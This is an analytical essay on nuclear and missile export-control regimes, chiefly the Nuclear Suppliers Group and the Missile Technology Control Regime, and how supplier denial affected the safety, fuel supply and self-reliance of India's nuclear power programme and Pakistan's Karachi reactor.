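# Technology Denial and Its Effects on Safety and Self-Reliance: Nuclear, Missile and AI Chip Controls

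## What technology denial regimes control and how to judge them

A technology denial regime is an arrangement in which states that can supply a dangerous technology refuse it to others. Two of the best known are the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which has 48 member governments and covers nuclear exports, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which has 35 and covers exports of missiles, rockets and drones. Neither is based on a treaty. Members agree on shared lists and guidelines, and each government applies them through its own export licences. US limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China are a similar kind of policy.

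Technology denial is meant to keep a state from getting a weapon, or at least to delay it for some years. It can also push the state to build what it was denied, cut its engineers off from foreign safety advice, and leave its plants closed to foreign inspectors.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Nuclear trade began with few conditions. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, the United States declassified much of what it knew about atomic energy, and commercial exports followed. One of the first large transfers was CIRUS, a Canadian research reactor for India. Stewart (2025) notes in *Finally a functional regime*, a history drawn largely from British archives, that the reactor came without safeguards, partly because the two governments agreed to the transfer before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the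 IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The United States supplied heavy water for the reactor. India chemically separated plutonium from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing, and on 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device in what it described as a peaceful explosion.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, was a weak answer to this. Under Article III.2, the parties may not send nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a state without recognised nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporters, had just finished a list of the items the rule covered. But India had not signed the treaty, and neither had France, a major exporter that disliked any link between its sales and the NPT. So Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, and his planning staff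 proposed a separate meeting of suppliers. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London in 1975, and the group had grown to fifteen governments by February 1978, when the IAEA published the group's guidelines.

The guidelines centre on the trigger list, a catalogue of nuclear material, reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants and their specially made parts. Exporting a listed item "triggers" a demand for safeguards in the country that receives it. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, sets out the other conditions. The buyer's government must promise that the item will not be used for a nuclear explosion, protect it against theft, and pass it on to third countries only on the same terms. Since 1992 a second list has covered dual-use goods, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers, which have both industrial and nuclear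 uses. For these goods, members weigh the risk of diversion case by case, considering, for instance, whether the item suits the buyer's declared use and whether the buyer has a history of secret procurement.

The NSG's 48 members change its guidelines only by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. National licensing officers decide on individual sales under their own country's law, and nobody in the NSG checks whether those decisions follow the guidelines. The system depends on members notifying each other of the sales they deny. A member that receives a request another member has already refused consults that member first, because otherwise a buyer could go from supplier to supplier until one agreed. Reitmann reports that members now share less of this information because relations between several of them have worsened.

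Admission also requires consensus. India and Pakistan want to join. *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a reference page from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that China led the opposition to India's entry in 2016 and 2017 and in January 2019 made signing the NPT its condition for agreeing.

### From single plants to the whole country

The suppliers argued longest over how much of a country's nuclear activity safeguards should cover. Facility-specific safeguards apply to a single plant, usually an imported one, and to the material that passes through it. Full-scope safeguards apply to all of a state's nuclear activities. Under facility-specific safeguards, a state can run an inspected foreign reactor alongside an uninspected reactor of its own, and engineers can use what they learn at one in their work at the other.

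From the start, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted full-scope safeguards as a condition of every sale. France refused because it considered the NPT discriminatory, valued its independence in foreign policy, and did not want the suppliers to look like a cartel. British officials sought a compromise under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards, but the guidelines that France accepted in November 1975 left out the full-scope condition. The Carter administration then turned to reprocessing, which it took up in another forum. After September 1977, the full group did not meet until March 1991.

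For more than thirteen years, the NSG was a published set of rules without meetings, shared controls on dual-use goods, or a common requirement for full-scope safeguards. Some members adopted stricter rules on their own. The United States, for example, passed a law in 1978 that made full-scope safeguards a condition of its exports. The effects on a country that are attributed to the NSG in the 1980s therefore came mostly from the separate policies of a few suppliers, which matters when judging the regime's record.

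Iraq's secret weapons programme prompted the group to resume its work. Although a party to the NPT, Iraq had bought dual-use goods that no list covered and used them to make controlled equipment at home. France, meanwhile, had decided to join the treaty. At Warsaw in April 1992 the members adopted the dual-use list and agreed to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply to any state outside the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) reproduces the guidelines, which allow exceptions for contracts drawn up on or before 3 April 1992 and for supplies essential to the safe operation of an existing plant. In 2008 the group waived the full-scope condition for India.

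### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) founded the MTCR in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In 1992 the members extended its aim to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. MTCR members, who call themselves partners, treat it as an informal political understanding with no legal force. Much as in the NSG, they decide by consensus, each license their own exports, and have no common procedure for checking one another. India joined in 2016.

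The regime sorts goods into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, along with their main subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Partners apply a "strong presumption of denial" to these items, whatever their intended use, and may not export the factories that make them at all. Category II covers other systems with a range of at least 300 km, plus many components and materials, most of which also have non-weapons uses. A missile that can carry 600 kg for 400 km falls in Category I, while one that can carry only 200 kg over the same distance falls in Category II, where governments have much more freedom to approve exports. No member can veto another's exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*.

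Space launchers fall under the same rules as missiles because the technology is virtually identical. Under its guidelines, the regime is not meant to impede national space programmes as long as they could not contribute to weapons delivery, but that condition is hard to meet with a large rocket.

### Denial and conditional supply

Under conditional supply, a state that has been refused goods can still get them by accepting terms, usually inspection, whereas under denial it cannot get them whatever it does. The MTCR's ban on exporting factories for Category I items is a form of denial, and it applies even between partners.

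The NPT is the best-known case of conditional supply. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection. In return, Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, while the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. The NSG's trigger-list rules have the same form, since most states meet the full-scope condition and can buy. But for a state with a weapons programme outside the treaty, meeting that condition means giving up the programme. India is such a state. It first tested after the treaty's cut-off date of 1 January 1967, so the NPT counts it as a state without nuclear weapons. From 1992 until the 2008 waiver, the NSG rule therefore worked mostly as denial for India, although it was conditional supply for Mexico.

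Seen this way, the 1992 change was a gamble. Before it, a state that refused full-scope safeguards could still buy a reactor from some suppliers and would accept inspectors at that reactor. Afterwards, new sales of that kind were against the guidelines, and each time one fell through, the IAEA lost a plant it could have inspected. Some sales went ahead anyway. Reitmann records that Russia claimed the exception for older agreements when supplying India, as did China when supplying Pakistan, and that other members disputed both claims. The case for the stricter rule is that imports help a military programme indirectly, by training staff and freeing domestic uranium for other uses, and that treaty members have little reason to accept full inspection if outsiders can buy on easier terms. The case against it is that inspecting some plants is better than inspecting none. Which side is right depends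 on how many holdouts accepted full-scope safeguards and what the others did with the plants they built themselves.

Suppliers can also let a buyer use a technology without teaching it how to make it. Under the NSG guidelines, a buyer of a proven type of enrichment plant should accept it on terms that "do not permit or enable replication of the facilities", a practice often called a black box. The supplier still shares the information the buyer needs to install and run the plant safely, as long as this reveals no design or manufacturing secrets. So, at least on paper, a supplier can withhold manufacturing knowledge while sharing safety knowledge.

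Many developing countries regard these regimes as a cartel. Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, in *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* (2007), describe the suspicion that non-proliferation serves as cover for protecting the nuclear industries of established powers. Reitmann replies that European Union controls covered 2 per cent of exports in 2022 and stopped 0.04 per cent. These figures are some reassurance about trade in general, but they are little guide to nuclear trade, and they leave out sales for which nobody applied because refusal was obvious in advance.

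### Four questions for each case

In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, Goswami points out that suppliers have different aims. Some want to shut a state out permanently, while others want to slow it down until it will negotiate. A regime can fail at the first aim and succeed at the second. Four questions cover most of what is at stake under either aim.

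Denial can be judged by how long it delayed the state and what the state lost, including money and output. The delay should be measured as the gap between when the state got the technology and when it would have had it with foreign help. For a power plant, lost output shows in the load factor, which is the plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce if it always ran at full power.

A denial regime can be judged partly by the indigenous capability the target state develops, meaning what it can design, make and keep running without foreign suppliers. A state may have some of these abilities but not others. For example, it may copy a reactor but still import its fuel. Much of the difficulty in building this capability lies in tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. Customs officers can stop a pump at the border, but they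 cannot take back what foreign engineers have already taught local ones.

Accidents are too rare to show how denial affected safety, so the evidence has to come from whether operators could get spare parts, whether they heard about faults at similar plants abroad, and whether foreign specialists came to look at their plants.

One test of a denial regime is how much of the target state's programme stayed open to inspectors. For nuclear plants, one can count how many are under IAEA safeguards. The test is harder to apply to missiles because no agency inspects rocket factories as the IAEA inspects reactors, and a state refused technology under the MTCR has no comparable inspection to offer in exchange.

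The answers can conflict. A ten-year delay may be very valuable if a government changes or a rivalry eases in the meantime. It is less valuable if the country ends up with home-built plants that are closed to outsiders, because those plants will remain after the delay ends.

### The problem of the counterfactual

All four questions require comparing what happened in a state with what would have happened there without the denial. The usual shortcut is to note that several states refused by suppliers now make the technology themselves, and to conclude that refusal made them self-reliant. This conclusion can be wrong, as an invented example shows.

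When a country becomes self-reliant after being denied technology, that outcome alone does not show that denial caused it. Suppose two countries, Norland and Sudland, both ask to buy an enrichment plant. Norland already has a laboratory, a thousand engineers and a budget to build its own plant, while Sudland only wants fuel for its power stations. Norland's laboratory alarms the suppliers, so they sell only to Sudland. Fifteen years later, Norland runs a plant of its own design and Sudland still buys its spare parts abroad. Norland had planned to build the industry anyway and might have finished in ten years with foreign help. In that case, denial delayed it by five years and taught it little that it would not have learned anyway. But if Norland would have neglected its laboratory once it could buy a plant, then denial did create the industry.

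Real suppliers choose their targets much as the invented ones do. According to the NSG's account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), almost all refusals by members have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Most of the refused states therefore already had something to hide or protect. Stewart notes that Pakistan had already started a weapons programme when France told it in March 1977 that it would not deliver a reprocessing plant. India's 1974 nuclear explosion, which led to the NSG's creation, followed a period of generous supply.

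Goswami argues, perhaps rightly, that countries such as India can turn denial into a long-term advantage, but also finds that successful home-grown development depends on scientific expertise, money and political will. A country with all three had a good chance of building the technology whether or not anyone refused to sell it.

Judgments of denial can also err in the opposite direction. Denial leaves little to study where it works best, because a government that looked at the cost and never started has no programme for historians to describe. A list of famous programmes that survived denial will therefore make denial look weaker than it was.

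No method removes the difficulty, but some evidence is more useful than the outcome alone. Budgets and plans from before the refusal show what a government already intended. Where suppliers cut a state off from one technology but kept selling it another, the two can be compared. The sequence of events inside a programme also helps, especially where engineers dropped a foreign design or began their own within months of losing a supplier.

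## India's nuclear power programme under denial

Before its 1974 test, India relied mainly on the United States and Canada for nuclear technology. An American company had built two boiling-water reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, and Canada was helping India build two heavy-water reactors in Rajasthan. After the test, Canada ended its cooperation, and the United States later stopped sending fuel to Tarapur. India would not accept full-scope safeguards to regain access, so until 2008 it designed, built and fuelled most of its power reactors itself.

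### From a Canadian design to an Indian one

A pressurised heavy-water reactor uses water in which deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, replaces ordinary hydrogen. Heavy water absorbs so few neutrons that the reactor can run on natural uranium, and its owner needs no enrichment plant. This suits a state that has lost its fuel suppliers, provided it can make the heavy water and mine enough uranium.

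After Canada withdrew, the Department of Atomic Energy, which runs India's nuclear programme, finished the second Rajasthan unit. The first had joined the grid in 1973, but the second did not start until 1981, partly because Canadian help had ended. Two units at Madras followed in 1983 and 1985. The Atomic Energy Regulatory Board's *PHWR Based Nuclear Power Projects*, a chapter from the regulator's history, describes the designs and equipment of all these early plants as largely based on imported units. Narora, in northern India, was the first station with an Indian 220 MW design, and its first unit started in 1989. The Department built more 220 MW units at Kakrapar, Kaiga and Rajasthan, then two 540 MW units at Tarapur, which started in 2005 and 2006. It later moved to 700 MW units, beginning at Kakrapar.

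Delhi Policy Group's *India's Evolving Nuclear Energy Landscape* (2025) takes the common Indian view that sanctions set the sector back but also forced it to become self-sufficient. The setback is easier to accept than the claim that sanctions forced self-sufficiency. The committee that reviewed Narora's design dates from 1974, the year of the test, so Indian engineers were already working towards their own version when their partners left. Denial did not give India the idea of self-sufficiency, but it removed the option of buying more reactors and probably made the Department more determined.

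Self-reliance also meant repairing reactors without the original designer. In 1988 and 1989 the manifolds that spread heavy water inside the Madras reactors broke up, and the water jets and loose pieces damaged nearby tubes. *25 Years of Safety Regulation*, the regulator's official history, describes how the operator reversed the flow, using the old outlet as the inlet (Sundararajan, Parthasarathy and Sinha, 2008). The reactors kept running, but at 75 per cent of full power.

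### Targets and results

India's nuclear planners promised 8,000 MW of capacity by 1980, but India had only about 7,400 MW in 2024. According to Outlook India's *How Safe Are Our N-Reactors*, the Department of Atomic Energy cut a later target, for 2000, from 10,000 MW to 6,050 MW, and India had only 1,695 MW in 1995.

Denial cannot explain the first of these failures, the missed 1980 target. All the reactors that India had running, under construction or in design in 1974, from Tarapur to Narora, would have totalled less than 1,800 MW. Even if every partner had stayed and every project had finished on time, India would have fallen more than 6,000 MW short.

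Tellis (2023), in *Completing the U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Agreement*, attributes part of the long-run shortfall to sanctions and the rest to scarce finance, trouble acquiring land, and design faults. The history of individual plants fits this explanation. The Department proposed a 500 MW-class heavy-water reactor in 1985, and the regulator approved construction of two at Tarapur in 1993. The operator started building in 2000 and brought the first unit to criticality within five years. Suppliers' refusals can hardly explain the seven-year delay after approval, since the design was Indian. Lack of money is the likelier reason, although the official history does not give one.

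Some of the worst design faults came with imported equipment. The Rajasthan turbines were a British design that a Canadian contractor chose in the 1960s, and their first blade broke in July 1974, before denial could have had any effect on them. Nuclear Engineering International's *Dealing with turbine blade failures in India* lists blade failures at every heavy-water station of that period, with outages lasting one to 22 months.

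### Uranium as the binding constraint

By the late 1990s the reactors were running well. The state-owned operator, the Nuclear Power Corporation, reported load factors of 60 per cent in 1995-96 and 75 per cent in 1998-99. A. Gopalakrishnan, who had chaired the regulator from 1993 to 1996, objected that these figures looked better than they should because the operator measured output against reduced ratings. Each Tarapur unit, for instance, was rated at 160 MW, down from an original 210 MW. Still, load factors were rising, and Singh, in *Fresh uranium imports save nuke power programme*, gives a figure of over 80 per cent for 2000-01.

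It then fell to between 40 and 50 per cent in 2006-07. The NSG's rules had not changed, but India had started up new reactors at Kaiga and Rajasthan and the two large units at Tarapur, and its uranium mines had not kept pace. The fuel shortage also delayed two finished units in Rajasthan.

*India's Worsening Uranium Shortage* (Curtis, 2007), a report from a US government laboratory, estimated that India produced at most 430 tonnes of uranium a year. Of this, 230 tonnes came from its mines and 200 from by-product sources, some of them old stocks that were nearly used up. Its heavy-water power reactors needed 455 tonnes. The gap of 25 tonnes, or about 5 per cent, is far too small by itself to cut load factors almost in half, but the weapons programme also drew on this uranium. The mines alone would have covered only about half of what the power reactors needed.

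Curtis blames NSG restrictions for India's dependence on its own mines. That is correct but incomplete, because India also had uranium that it was not extracting. In his earlier work, Tellis attributed the shortfall to short-term problems rather than a lack of uranium in the ground, according to Carnegie Endowment's *New Report Addresses Critiques of U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation* (2006). A single mill processed all the ore, and new mines in other states could not start producing before 2009. Singh quotes an official who complained that every state wanted the benefits of the technology but none wanted the mining. The shortage therefore had a domestic cause, and denial removed the usual remedy of buying uranium abroad.

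The NSG's 2008 waiver allowed India to import uranium, and by August 2010 it had received 868 tonnes from France, Kazakhstan and Russia, roughly two years' worth of its own production. *PLF of Nuclear Power Generation* (2010), a government answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, allows a comparison between reactors using imported and domestic uranium. In 2009-10 India had 19 reactors with a total capacity of 4,560 MW. Five of them, with 960 MW, used imported uranium and ran at high load factors. The other fourteen used domestic uranium, and the operator ran them at reduced power to make the fuel last. The average load factor for all 19 was 61 per cent, up from 50 per cent the year before. If the five ran at 90 to 100 per cent, the fourteen must have averaged a little over half of their capacity.

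The five reactors performed better because they had enough fuel, not because their designs were better. The two American units at Tarapur account for only 320 MW of the 960, and the other three must have been heavy-water reactors, because India then had no third type in commercial operation. Heavy-water reactors were therefore running near full power on foreign uranium and well below it on Indian uranium.

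The plants generated 18.6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009-10 at a load factor of 61 per cent. At the same ratio, a drop in load factor from 80 to 50 per cent cuts output by about 9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, almost half of the 2009-10 total. For a few years before 2008, this loss was probably the largest measurable effect of denial on India's power supply. India could have avoided much of it by opening uranium mines sooner.

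### The safety exception and Tarapur's fuel

Tarapur's two American reactors always depended on a foreign supplier for fuel because they burn enriched uranium, which India did not make in the quantities they needed. The United States delivered fuel until 1980, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*. France took over in 1983, under the existing safeguards.

*Limiting guidelines* (2000), an article in the Indian news magazine Frontline, describes India's efforts to fuel the Tarapur plant after the US-Indian agreement behind it expired in 1993. France, which had to apply the NSG's full-scope rule, stopped its deliveries. India placed Tarapur under a new safeguards agreement on its own initiative in 1994, and China, not yet an NSG member, supplied a fixed amount of fuel from 1995. Meanwhile India tried a substitute fuel made with plutonium from its own reprocessing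 plants, loading 12 assemblies. It also wanted to reprocess Tarapur's spent fuel, but the United States objected, and India had not done so by 2000.

When the Chinese fuel was running low, Russia offered more. As an NSG member, Russia needed an exception to the full-scope rule, and it relied on paragraph 4(b) of the guidelines. Under the text that the IAEA circulates, a supplier may invoke this paragraph only in exceptional cases, for goods deemed essential to the "safe operation" of a plant that is under safeguards. The supplier should inform the other members and, if appropriate, consult them. The guidelines do not define safe operation or specify who decides what is essential to it, so in practice the government that wants to sell decides.

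Russia had prepared its legal position. Its 1992 export rules were stricter than the NSG's and had no safety exception. President Putin added one by decree in May 2000, and in August Moscow agreed to supply Tarapur. At an NSG meeting that December, most members objected. Russia shipped the fuel anyway, and on 16 February 2001 the US State Department protested in *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India* (Reeker, 2001). The statement called the shipment a violation of Russia's commitments and asked Russia to cancel the arrangement. It restated the full-scope rule but did not mention the exception Russia relied on.

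The logic of the US objection is that a reactor shuts down when it runs out of fuel and is then safer than when running, so new fuel serves electricity supply, not safety. However, the clause refers to safe operation, which assumes that the plant operates, and does not list what may count as essential. Frontline noted that the wording was so loose that a supplier could justify almost any export as a safety measure, and asked why France had not used the exception if it covered fuel.

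India's defence of the supply did not settle whether Tarapur needed the fuel for safety. When Russia agreed to supply the plant again in 2006, the Embassy of India (2006) published a spokesman's statement that the fuel would let it continue to operate "in safety" and provide much-needed electricity to the western grid. Officials quoted in Rediff's *Russian fuel for Tarapur within NSG guidelines* (2006) said Tarapur needed the fuel urgently to avoid shutting down. These are good reasons to want fuel, but they concern electricity supply more than the risk of accidents.

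Politics mattered more than the wording of paragraph 4(b), which gave Russia the same permission in 2004 as in 2006. Russia announced in December 2004 that it would not resupply Tarapur (Arms Control Association, 2006), but reversed that decision some time after the United States and India announced their plan for civil nuclear cooperation in July 2005. By then the United States had also softened its objection. Its spokesman accepted that India needed fuel and asked only that deliveries wait for steps India had not yet taken.

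The exception would have fitted another Indian request much better. By the 1990s the Tarapur reactors were old, and parts of their interior were hard to reach. Frontline's *An alarmist view on nuclear safety* (1999) gives both Gopalakrishnan's account and the operator's. Gopalakrishnan writes that India asked the United States for help inspecting the reactors in 1994, and that the United States refused, although the plant was under safeguards and the exception was two years old. He warned US officials that they would bear moral responsibility for an accident, and they answered that India could always shut the reactors down. India kept them running. The operator says that it later inspected them with its own robots and found them safe, while Gopalakrishnan says that the inspections covered at best half of the accessible places.

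This is the clearest case of denial harming nuclear safety in India. A supplier withheld a service that had little military value, and the plant kept running with less inspection than its regulator wanted. The exception allows a supplier to help but does not require it to.

### Narora and Kaiga

India's two best-known accidents at power reactors are harder to blame on isolation. Early on 31 March 1993, two blades broke off the turbine of Narora's first unit. The unbalanced turbine shook violently and broke the lines carrying hydrogen and lubricating oil, and the resulting fire spread along the cables. Within about seven minutes the unit had lost all its power, because the four sets of supply cables, including the backups, shared one duct with no fire-resistant material between them. The blackout lasted 17 hours. Smoke drove the operators out of the control room, and the emergency control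 room did not work.

The operators at Narora had shut the reactor down within a minute, but its fuel went on producing heat. Some of them climbed the building by the light of portable lamps and opened valves to pour boron, which absorbs neutrons, into the core. Others started diesel pumps meant for fire-fighting to supply cooling water. They succeeded, and the accident released no radioactivity. The plant had the boron system because the committee that reviewed its design had asked for it. The regulator rated the accident at level 3 on the international scale, which runs to 7.

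*Safety First?* (Ramana and Kumar, 2010) reports that in 1989 General Electric told the Indian manufacturer, Bharat Heavy Electricals, about a design flaw that had caused cracks in similar turbines elsewhere, and recommended a change. The manufacturer prepared drawings and urged the operator to replace the blades, but the operator did nothing until after the fire. "General Electric" here is almost certainly GEC of Britain, a separate company from the American General Electric, since the turbine design was British and engineers tested the blades at GEC's British works after the accident. Gopalakrishnan tells the same story in an Outlook India interview, *'Threat Of A Serious Nuclear Accident Is Real'*, and names GEC.

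In its reply in Frontline, the operator accepts that GEC had found cracks in other countries but disputes what GEC advised. It says GEC recommended a first inspection after 20,000 hours of running. Narora's blades failed after 16,000 hours, and the operator blames wide swings in the frequency of the northern Indian grid, which it could not control. Gopalakrishnan answers that the 20,000-hour figure applied to turbines with little vibration and that the operator should have known its own vibrated more.

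The operator also had its own evidence. Nuclear Engineering International reports that an inspection of Narora's second unit in December 1992, less than four months before the fire at the first unit, found 30 of the metal rods that tie the turbine's long blades together missing or broken. Without these rods, the blades' natural frequency drops from 112 Hz to around 100 Hz, which is twice the frequency of the Indian grid, and they start to resonate.

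The warning got through because the turbine side of the plant had never been fully cut off. GEC, for instance, supplied a redesigned rotor to Rajasthan in 1989. If a lack of foreign contact had been the main danger, one would expect the worst failure in the nuclear part of the plant, where there was least contact, and not in equipment whose designer was still sending advice. A government reply, Lok Sabha's *Written Answers* (1993), also lists turbine fires at nuclear plants in the United States, Spain, Canada and Taiwan, none of which had been isolated.

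The cables are even stronger evidence of a domestic failure. After a fire at the American plant Browns Ferry in 1975, US regulators required plants to protect and separate their cables, and other countries did the same. The lesson was public years before Narora started up. In 1985, a cable fire also disabled four pumps at Rajasthan. Sundararajan and colleagues, who had no interest in making the regulator look bad, acknowledge that Narora's builders had not fully followed the review committee's advice on cable routing. They add that before 1993 the regulator had no systematic programme of inspections and visited mostly after something had gone wrong.

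In May 1994, about 130 tonnes of concrete fell from the underside of Kaiga's inner containment dome, the shell meant to hold in radioactivity after an accident. The reactor was still under construction and held no fuel. Fourteen workers had minor injuries. The regulator's expert committee found that the steel tensioning cables were too closely spaced near the openings for the steam generators and had overloaded the concrete when workers tightened them. The committee asked for radial reinforcement and independent checks of all design work.

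Gopalakrishnan blames a cosy relationship between the operator's civil engineers and the private firms that drew up the design. He also blames his own agency, which had almost no civil engineers to check it. He says the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted him to withdraw his independent inquiry. The operator replies that it reviewed the design strictly, rebuilt the dome with stronger concrete and accepted a three-year delay.

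A foreign partner might have caught the error. India's first formal reactor safety report, for the CIRUS research reactor, exists because the Canadians insisted on one, and Bhabha, the programme's founder, had a British specialist review it. The earlier, Indian-built Apsara reactor had no such report. When Canada left, India lost an outsider who could demand safety reports. An independent Indian reviewer could have done the same job, but the Department had not created one. The Department funds the regulator, which reports to the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by the Department's head. Gopalakrishnan estimates that more than 95 per cent of the members of the regulator's evaluation committees were on the Department's payroll.

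Denial may have protected this arrangement, because people in a besieged programme can more easily treat criticism as disloyalty. In a letter to Frontline, the operator accused foreign critics of the "white man's burden" and of running down India's self-reliance. However, the Department had supervised itself since the 1950s, when foreign help was plentiful, and the end of isolation did not bring the improvement one would expect if isolation had been the cause. *'One in infinity'* (Ramana and Kumar, 2014) examines how Indian authorities responded to the 2011 Fukushima accident and to an earlier accident at home, and concludes that the authorities still appear not to learn from accidents.

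The regulator and the operator did make changes. After the Narora fire, the regulator ordered turbine inspections at the other stations, which found cracks at Madras. It also required changes to blades and fire protection and set up a directorate for regular inspections. In 1995, under Gopalakrishnan, it listed about 130 unresolved safety issues. The operator counted 95 of these as its responsibility and said in 1999 that it had dealt with 78 and was working on the rest. Gopalakrishnan counters that the Department had known about many of the issues since 1979.

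The operator also had some contact with its foreign counterparts. Its engineers took part in safety reviews abroad through the IAEA and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and India regained some of the lost contact by joining the CANDU Owners Group, an association for operators of Canadian-type reactors. In March 2005, more than three years before the waiver, India also ratified the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which states review each other's reports.

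Isolation did harm where India asked for help and did not get it, as with the Tarapur inspections. It may have raised the risk elsewhere, for example because India had few specialists in turbine vibration. But at Narora the decisive information was already in the country, and at Kaiga India could have done the missing check itself.

### The 2008 waiver and the separation plan

In July 2005 the United States and India agreed to resume civil nuclear trade, although India would keep its nuclear weapons. India had to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspection. According to Arms Control Today's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal*, India's March 2006 plan designated as civilian 14 of the 22 reactors then running or under construction. India agreed to phase in safeguards on those 14 by 2014 and keep them permanently.

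Six of the 14 reactors, all involving a foreign supplier, already had safeguards or were due to get them: the two at Tarapur from the United States, the first two in Rajasthan, and two that Russia was building at Kudankulam in the south. India had not let inspectors into any of the power reactors it built entirely on its own after 1974. The plan opened eight Indian-built reactors at Narora, Kakrapar and Rajasthan to inspection.

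The NSG agreed to the waiver in September 2008. Besides the separation plan, according to NonPro Archive's *India NSG Exemption*, India committed to an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access, and to national export controls in line with the NSG's. It also agreed not to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology. In return, members may sell India listed items for use in safeguarded civil plants. The waiver did not require India to sign the NPT.

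Fuel arrived within two years, but foreign reactors took longer. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* reports that US companies held back partly because of an August 2010 Indian law on accident liability. According to ORF America's *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Advances Along Two Tracks*, a new law, SHANTI, caps the operator's liability and reduces the supplier's exposure, and the US government authorised the American company Holtec in 2025 to share small-reactor technology with Indian firms.

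Critics feared that imported uranium would free Indian uranium for bombs. Tellis answered in 2006 that uranium had never limited India's arsenal and that India's leaders showed no intention of expanding it dramatically. He may be right about their intention, but Curtis counted the weapons programme as a further demand on a supply that was already too small, so imports for the civilian plants must have eased the competition for Indian uranium. Outsiders cannot check how India used the uranium this freed.

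As of 2026, the eight reactors that India kept off the civilian list, which total 2,400 MW, are still outside safeguards: four at Kaiga, two at Madras and the two 540 MW units at Tarapur. The Nuclear Suppliers Group waiver allows members to supply only safeguarded plants, so these eight still have to run on India's own uranium.

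## Pakistan's Karachi reactor after Canada withdrew its support

Pakistan also lost its nuclear supplier, Canada, because of India's 1974 test. Its only power reactor at the time was the 137 MW Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP), a Canadian heavy-water reactor on the coast west of the city. Pakistani engineers had taken no part in designing or building it.

Canadian General Electric built the Karachi plant under a turnkey contract of May 1965, which made it responsible for designing, building and starting up the whole plant before handing it over. The company imported almost all the equipment, according to *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)* (Mian 2000), a critical study from a research institute in Islamabad. It had not built a power reactor before and never built another. Canada financed $51 million of the $63 million cost, and its state reactor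 company, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, promised technical support for the reactor's lifetime. Pakistan agreed to use the plant's nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and in October 1969 it accepted IAEA safeguards there. The reactor first supplied electricity in October 1971.

In December 1974 Canada tightened its terms for nuclear exports and asked existing customers to accept them too. It wanted Pakistan to promise not to make any nuclear explosive, even a "peaceful" one, and to seek Canadian consent before reprocessing fuel from the reactor. *Exporting Disaster* (Martin 1996), a report for a Canadian anti-nuclear campaign, recounts that Pakistan called it unfair to apply new conditions to an old contract. On 22 December 1976 Canada announced that it would supply only states that had ratified the NPT or accepted full-scope safeguards. Pakistan, which had started a secret weapons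 programme in 1972, would do neither. Canada then stopped sending fuel, heavy water, spare parts and technical help, and cancelled a $3.5 million deal for a fuel fabrication plant.

The announced policy covered future contracts, but Canada also ended the support it had promised for the life of the existing Karachi reactor. That reactor was under safeguards, and the plutonium that caused the alarm had come from a Canadian-supplied reactor in India. The NSG's safety exception might have covered some of the lost supplies, but the group did not adopt it until 1992.

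### The operating record

The reactor's output collapsed within three years of Canada's withdrawal. Its energy availability fell from 52.8 per cent in 1974 to 2.7 per cent in 1979, when a lack of fuel and parts kept it shut for most of the year. Energy availability is roughly the energy a reactor could deliver in a year as a share of what it would deliver at full power all year. Averages of Mian's yearly figures show how long the recovery took.

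| Years | Fuel and outside help | Average energy availability |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–76 | Canadian fuel, parts and advice | 43% |
| 1977–80 | No Canadian supplies, fuel running out | 15% |
| 1981–89 | Pakistani fuel, no help from the designer | 20% |
| 1990–97 | Pakistani fuel, limited Canadian help | 38% |

The best year after the cut-off was 1994, at 47.8 per cent. The operator's own records are slightly more favourable for that year. *Experience in CANDU Fuel for KANUPP and Establishment of Supporting Facilities*, by Shabbir, who ran Pakistan's nuclear fuel programme, gives an output of 586.5 million kilowatt-hours for 1994. By that count, the plant had just passed its old record of 583.9 million, set in 1974.

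The reactor also stopped often. Hussain's *Karachi Nuclear Power Plant*, a paper from the plant's own staff, counts 280 outages in 23 years, or about 12 a year. He attributes a quarter of them to equipment, 13 per cent to grid disturbances and 8 per cent to human error.

Hussain gives the plant a lifetime availability of 55.9 per cent, while Mian gives 28.6 per cent. Both figures are right. Hussain's is the share of time the plant was available to run, and Mian's is the energy it produced as a share of what it would have produced running constantly at full power. The Karachi plant was available for a little over half the time and, when it ran, averaged about 70 MW, half its full power. Its output was therefore about 28 per cent of the maximum, close to the load factor of 28.4 per cent that Hussain himself reports.

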